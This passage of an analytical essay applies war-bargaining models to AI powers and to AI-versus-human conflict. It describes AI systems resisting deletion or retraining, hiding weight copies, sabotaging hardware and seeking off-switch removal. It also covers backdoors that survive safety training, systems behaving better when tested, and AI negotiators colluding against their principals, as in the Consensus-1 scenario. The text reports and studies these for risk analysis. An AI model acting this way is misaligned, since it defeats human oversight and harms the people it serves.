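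The accounts also leave out the suffering of the people who lose. When holding conquered territory takes few resources, counting that suffering as a loss of more than 0.8 would make war worse overall than an armed peace. The lives and freedom of a whole population are surely worth more than that. If defeat took another 2 from the loser, two equally strong powers would each expect 3.4 from war and 4 from peace, and both would prefer peace because either might lose.

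This protection weakens when one side is sure to win. Suppose A cannot lose and does not care what happens to B's people. It expects 9.3 from war after deducting its half of the cost of fighting and the cost of holding B. An armed peace leaves only 8 to divide, so A would still prefer war even if B offered it the entire prize. B could make a better offer only by agreeing to disarm, which would save both sides' arms spending, but B could not then make A keep any promise about how it would treat B's people.

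## Conquest, merger or treaty between AI powers

A power that expects to win a war easily can instead threaten its rival into surrendering, or offer terms good enough that the rival joins by choice. Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Annexation or Conquest?*, compare all three options in a model of how empires grow, in which Romans want a country ruled by Barbarians. The Romans can pay the Barbarian rulers to join the empire (uncoerced annexation), send an army so strong that the Barbarians give up without a fight (coerced annexation), or attempt conquest with a smaller army, which the Barbarians will resist and may defeat.

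### Buying, threatening or attacking

The choice depends on two numbers. The first, *k*, is what the country is worth to the Romans divided by what it is worth to its present rulers. *k* is more than 1 if the Romans would govern the country better, open it to trade or use it to guard a frontier. The second, θ, is how much a unit of Roman military spending achieves compared with a unit of Barbarian spending. If the Romans spend *g* and the Barbarians spend *h*, the Romans win with probability θ*g*/(θ*g* + *h*).

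The Barbarians see the Roman army before they decide how much to spend on defense. If the country is worth ω to them, they surrender to an army of size ω/θ, because even their first unit of defense spending would save them no more than it cost. An army that large is worthwhile for the Romans when θ*k* is at least 2. If θ*k* is lower, the Romans either buy the country or send a smaller army, which wins with probability θ*k*/2. Buying is profitable only if *k* is more than 1, and it is better than force only if θ is no more than 1.

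The model has no separate term for holding cost, but a lower holding cost raises *k*, because the empire keeps more of what it takes. Suppose a country is worth 100 to its rulers and would be worth 150 to an empire before holding costs, both in present value. Suppose also that θ is 1.5 and that sending any army costs 20, in present value, on top of the cost of the army itself.

| Holding cost | Empire's best choice | Chance of success | Expected gain |
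|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Leave the country alone | – | 0 |
| 60 | Attempt conquest | 68% | 10 |
| 30 | Attempt conquest | 90% | 34 |
| 10 | Demand surrender | 100% | 53 |

When the cost of holding the country falls below about 77, conquest becomes worth attempting and war follows. When it falls below about 17, the country is valuable enough for the empire to send overwhelming force, and the country's rulers surrender without a war.

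The table uses the same holding cost however the empire acquires a country. In practice, people who joined willingly probably need fewer guards. If a willing country costs only 10 to hold, buying it earns 40, which is more than force earns unless a country taken by force costs less than about 24 to hold. A strong power therefore has a reason to prefer merger while occupation is expensive, but automated policing would remove that reason. If a forced annexation also cost only 10 to hold, the threat would earn 53, compared with 40 for the purchase.

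Whether a people surrenders also depends on what they expect to happen to them after defeat. Suppose the Barbarians would lose 300 instead of 100 if defeated, because the conqueror does not need their labor and will not support them. An army large enough to make them surrender would then cost 200, more than the country is worth. With a holding cost of 10, the empire's best option is a small attack with a 35% chance of success and an expected gain of about 5. A conqueror known to abandon conquered populations would therefore face more resistance.

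However, Grossman and Mendoza count only what the country's rulers would lose. A conqueror could promise the rulers a comfortable life and get the country to surrender even if its people would have fought. Rome did something similar on its frontiers, where it gave friendly kings land and paid tribal chiefs who kept their subjects under control.

The model fits many historical cases. Early Rome fought its neighbors, but by the third century BCE it had a professional standing army whose strength was well known, and many Italian and Greek states surrendered without a battle. Nazi Germany took Austria and Czechoslovakia by threat, but it had to attack Poland, which resisted its threats and had promises of British and French help. Hungary and Romania joined Germany's alliance in return for land or protection. The Mongols had very effective armies but mostly attacked rather than winning by threat,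 which Grossman and Mendoza attribute to a lack of resources. A people of about one million could not field an overwhelming force against China.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Grossman and Mendoza estimate *k* and θ already knowing the outcome, so their model could explain almost any case. For example, they suggest that Rome would not buy Dacia because Dacia was too rich to gain much from annexation, and would not buy Scotland because Scotland was too poor.

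To expand without war, an AI power would probably need a large lead that its rival could see and enough industry to build an overwhelming force. Robot factories could supply that force within months. A lead that depends on a secret method of attack would not frighten a rival into surrendering, because the rival could not see it.

### One power or several?

The end point of consolidation is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own rule. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or an AI system, and it could leave its members much freedom. Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but warned that creating one by force could cause heavy losses if its opponents had significant power.

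In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains how a singleton could form even if several powers had advanced AI at first. If their AI systems did research a thousand times faster than people, a three-day lead would be worth about eight years of human research. If the next breakthrough were large enough, the leader could use it to overpower its rivals before they had anything comparable. The leader might also have less to fear from a counterattack if its decision-makers were digital, because it could restore them from backups even if an enemy destroyed nine-tenths of them.

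The argument depends on the leader keeping its discovery secret. Bostrom acknowledges that if spying speeds up as much as research does, a three-day lead will be worth no more than it is today. The leader also has to build any new weapon, and if production takes a month, a design finished three days earlier gives little advantage.

Bostrom also discusses why powers might grow larger without any breakthrough. Large organizations waste effort because their members pursue their own interests. Carl Shulman has suggested that a state could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one carefully tested digital mind, and replace each copy after a short time, before its loyalties could change. This would remove one of the oldest limits on the size of empires, the disloyalty of distant governors and generals. But the copies would share the same weaknesses, so anyone who found a way to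 deceive one could deceive them all.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn the value of a head start into a simple condition in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. An AI system that is ahead needs a certain attack time, *AT*, to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts later by a lag, *LT*, and needs a defense time, *DT*. The attack succeeds if

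*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

If the rival lags by 15 days, needs 3 days to build a defense and faces an attack that takes 30, it is ready on day 18 and survives. If it lags by 60 days and the attack takes 6, the same defense is ready 57 days too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attack will often be quicker than defense, at least in cyberwar when neither side spends much. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in the other side's software, while the defender has to find nearly all of them.

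More rivals make a single winner less likely. A leader with a 90% chance of disabling each rival has only a 35% chance of disabling all ten, if the attacks are independent. An AI system that is unsure whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with several powers than with one. If each AI system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner probably won't share them, but about ten out of a hundred systems would.

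Their model's most serious limitation is that it leaves out bargaining. They reply that the follower has no reason to make concessions, since the leader would still gain from attacking afterward. This commitment problem does not prevent every deal. Fearon found that rivals can avoid war if power shifts smoothly with each concession. A follower that knew it would lose might also surrender, which would still leave one power. The formula is therefore a better guide to when a leader could win than to whether it would fight.

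The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects many AI powers to last, which he calls "AI polytheism", in contrast to the "monotheism" of a single dominant AI (Millidge 2025, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). In a later essay, he argues that a leader can break away only if it doubles its abilities much faster than its rivals can catch up. Training a new model takes three to six months, so a leader with a six-month advantage could improve itself only once or twice in that time. He also expects each improvement to be harder than the last. The recent speed-up that METR found in OpenAI's published pretraining losses is some evidence against this, unless OpenAI was only catching up.

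Even without a sudden breakthrough, a leading AI power might grow a little faster than its rivals until it could absorb them. Millidge thinks the rivals would stop it by forming a coalition, as people do in multiplayer strategy games when one player gets too strong. He expects this to leave a few AI powers in fairly stable alliances.

This argument relies on a coalition against the leader, which might not hold together. Millidge acknowledges that players in a game can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, unlike historical states, whose coalitions often failed. AI powers might negotiate faster than kings did, but a leader could also use that speed to offer coalition members separate deals to leave.

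Millidge describes how a power could win almost everything without conquering anybody on Earth, by keeping its rivals from launching self-copying spacecraft. It alone would then settle the rest of the universe. He thinks distant colonies would be very hard to attack, so the rivals could not take them later.

The LessWrong essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* roughly estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading AI project will try to dominate the world rather than share power. The author guesses that three-quarters of attempts to dominate would end with humanity destroyed or disempowered, compared with one-quarter of attempts to share power. Overall, this gives a 17% chance of one dominant nation, 25% of a lasting balance and 58% of catastrophe. These are one person's guesses, but the reasoning behind them points to a further risk of seeking conquest. A project racing in secret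 to dominate its rivals has less time to make its own AI safe and may lose control of it.

### When the loser is an AI system

Conquered powers have so far been made up of people. A multipolar AI world might also include powers that are AI systems, with data centers, power stations and robots but few or no human members. A conqueror would need only such a system's hardware, energy and land. Software is easy to duplicate, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, so a victor with its own AI could erase the loser's and install copies of its own, which Germany could not do with French engineers when it occupied France.

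The victor could also keep the defeated system's weights and retrain the system to serve it. This might be worthwhile if the loser had skills the victor lacked, but it would be risky. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared in their input, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A captured system might likewise remain hostile after retraining, while running the victor's factories, so deleting and replacing it would be safer.

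Territory with no population would take fewer resources to hold. In the ledger with automated production and policing, the conqueror gained 510 if it abandoned the people and 110 if it supported them. If nobody lived there and guarding the hardware cost 1 a year instead of 3, it would gain 550, which is 440 more than if it supported a population. Cheaper guarding accounts for 40 of that, and the other 400 is the support that a conqueror with any moral concern for people would have had to pay.

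However, the victor might have to look for surviving copies. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A hidden copy could resume work as soon as it had enough chips, whereas human exiles need years to raise a new army. The victor could control chips, which are much harder to hide than files, but it would have to monitor data centers in countries it had not conquered, and neutral countries might object to the inspections. If the search cost 10 a year, it would reduce the gain by 200.

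A defeated AI system could delete its weights within minutes, erase the codes that unlock its robots, and damage chips and power equipment before it lost control. Losing the hardware would matter more to a victor than losing weights it meant to replace anyway, though the land and energy sources would remain.

A threat of sabotage might be more believable from an AI system than from a government. A government that has lost a war may prefer to keep its factories intact for its people, but an AI system facing deletion has no such reason to spare them. It could also have a copy elsewhere and expect to rebuild. But a victor that could strike within seconds might leave the AI system no time to carry out the threat.

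How hard an AI system would fight depends on its goals. If its goal is to go on existing, it loses everything by being deleted. If its goal is to make something happen in the world, such as getting as many telescopes built as possible, defeat matters only because the victor won't build them. Its opponent could offer to build some telescopes in return for surrender. The opponent would lose less by doing this than by fighting a war, and the system might accept even if the terms included its own deletion.

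### The case for settling

AI powers could gain a lot from an agreement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says it could let them avoid wars and arms races, develop dangerous technology more slowly, and use the resources of space at the best pace. A settlement is especially attractive to a power whose wants are limited. If an AI system could do everything it wanted with 5% of the world's resources, a guaranteed 10% would be better for it than a 60% chance of everything.

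Cheap policing also makes agreements easier to enforce. In the earlier example of armed peace, two equal powers shared a prize worth 10 and spent a total of 2 on arms. Suppose they replaced those arms with a joint enforcer strong enough to stop either from cheating. It would have to watch both powers, so suppose it cost twice what a victor would spend to hold one.

| Route | Total cost when policing takes many resources | Total cost when policing takes few |
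|---|---|---|
| Armed peace | 2 | 2 |
| War, then holding the loser | 4 | 1.2 |
| Treaty with a joint enforcer | 6 | 0.4 |

A treaty is worse than war or armed peace when policing takes many resources, but when policing takes few, a treaty uses a third as many resources as war because nobody has to fight. The advantage may be larger, since a power that signed willingly should need less watching than a defeated enemy. The machines that let war use fewer resources than armed peace could therefore let a treaty use fewer than both.

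Bostrom suggests that the parties to a treaty jointly oversee the design of its enforcer and give the enforcer enough military strength to defeat any of them. It would in effect be a singleton, so a treaty, like conquest, could end with one power in charge. Under a treaty, though, every signatory would have a say in what that power does.

The parties could go further and merge their goals. Each would shut down its own AI and hand its machines to a new system that pursued both sides' goals, weighted by each side's strength. If A had a 60% chance of winning a war, the new system might give A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. Millidge similarly suggests that AI powers might share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth.

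*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a merger of this kind. In one of its two endings, the most advanced American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor called Consensus-1. Both governments believe that it will enforce a peace treaty between them, and they gradually replace their chips with new ones that run only Consensus-1. But neither original system shares its government's goals. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two systems' own goals, and it later kills nearly everybody. The scenario is fiction, but real AI negotiators could also make a deal that benefits themselves at the expense of the people they represent.

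AI systems may also be able to make promises that human governments can't. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency as possible ways to build trust. For example, one system might inspect another's code, or run a copy of it to see whether it would do what it promised. They also suggest privacy-preserving monitoring, which could confirm that a power was obeying a treaty without revealing its military secrets. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers AI parties that restrict their own future choices in ways others can check. Each party can learn the other's commitments through a server that both trust.

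### What could still prevent a treaty

Inspection may not improve as fast as concealment. Bostrom points out that digital minds could design a weapon while leaving little physical trace, and could encrypt their work. A leader could get past even a perfect lie detector by ordering subordinates to cheat and conceal it, then having the memory of giving the order erased before taking the test. Bostrom's remedy is for governments to commit to regular testing before anyone has had a chance to make such arrangements.

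The parties would also have to be sure of the enforcer's goals. Researchers cannot yet read a system's goals reliably from its weights, and a system that detects that it is being tested may behave better during the test. Since the enforcer would be stronger than all the signatories, a small hidden flaw could give one of them everything or, worse, leave the enforcer serving nobody's goals.

Even parties that trusted the enforcer might not agree on how to divide what it protects. In Bostrom's example, two people could share a dollar, but each feels entitled to sixty cents and refuses to take less, so neither gets anything. This problem could be worse among AI systems that can make unbreakable commitments. If one publicly committed to reject any deal that gave it less than 99%, the other could take 1% or get nothing. If both made that commitment, they could not reach a deal and might fight.

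This gives each party a reason to commit early, perhaps before it understands the situation. Hammond and colleagues include extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks of AI systems that can bind themselves. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that a party might make only partial commitments at first and settle the details after learning more. Bostrom hopes that AI powers would converge on some obvious standard of fairness. An equal split is an obvious standard for equal powers, but a power with a 90% chance of winning a war would probably reject it.

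The period before the enforcer is ready could be the most dangerous. A leading power would lose its military advantage once the enforcer became stronger, so it would have a reason to attack just before then. The powers could reduce the danger by building the enforcer while they are still evenly matched. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people start working on them beforehand.

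### War between AI systems and people

AI systems and people could also become rivals. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AI systems that have different goals from people, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He argues that what usually keeps rivals at peace, or limits their wars, may be missing in this case.

People and AI systems could easily disagree about who would win a war between them. They have never fought each other, and scores on tests of AI ability are weak evidence of who would win. Goldstein adds that many people may think of AI systems as tools that could never be serious opponents. Suppose people think they have a 90% chance of winning, the AI systems think they have a 60% chance, and a war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are fighting over. To settle without fighting, people would demand at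 least 72% and the AI systems at least 48%. These demands total 120%, so no division could satisfy both sides.

Goldstein also expects the balance of power to shift quickly toward AI systems, which would make their promises hard to trust. Some likely disputes are about power. For example, people may want AI systems to have an off-switch, and the systems may want permission to improve themselves. Any compromise on either issue would make one side stronger in the next dispute.

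If war began, the two sides might be unable to limit it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies restrain themselves by stopping at lines both can recognize without discussion, such as a river, a national border or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates this with a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore gains from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Without a line they both recognize, they may not be that confident.

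Many of the usual limits on warfare protect something that both sides have. Armies have spared enemy cities partly because they wanted the enemy to spare theirs. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return. Biological weapons might harm people but not AI systems. Data centers are often in or near cities, so people might be unable to attack the AI systems without killing other people.

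Each side could also have more to lose than most human enemies, because AI systems that won would not need people's labor, and people could delete the AI systems if they won. In the bargaining model, the risk of such losses makes both sides willing to concede more for peace. But it also makes it more dangerous to trust an opponent that is about to become stronger.

Goldstein proposes several ways to reduce the risk of war. People could measure AI abilities better, limit how fast they grow, and keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate. Each side could publish in advance what it would destroy in return for a given attack, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. For example, people might name the computing cluster they would attack if they lost a particular city. People could also give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides had land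 to lose and a border to respect.

A territory would give AI systems a reason for restraint, but it would also give them a secure base with its own energy and hardware. That would shift power toward them as surely as removing the off-switch. Goldstein's suggestion to let AI systems trade and own property is stronger, because they would lose some of their trade income in a war, but it would work only while people produced something worth buying. He also recommends bringing AI systems into democratic institutions, since democracies have almost never fought each other, though that record comes entirely from human democracies.

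These proposals apply only while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Goldstein accepts that bargaining theory explains little about dealings between people and a vastly stronger AI, just as it explains little about a person stepping on an anthill. If AI systems went from below human ability to far above it within a few months, people would have very little time to negotiate with them as equals. Of the measures he proposes, only limiting the growth of AI abilities would lengthen that time.
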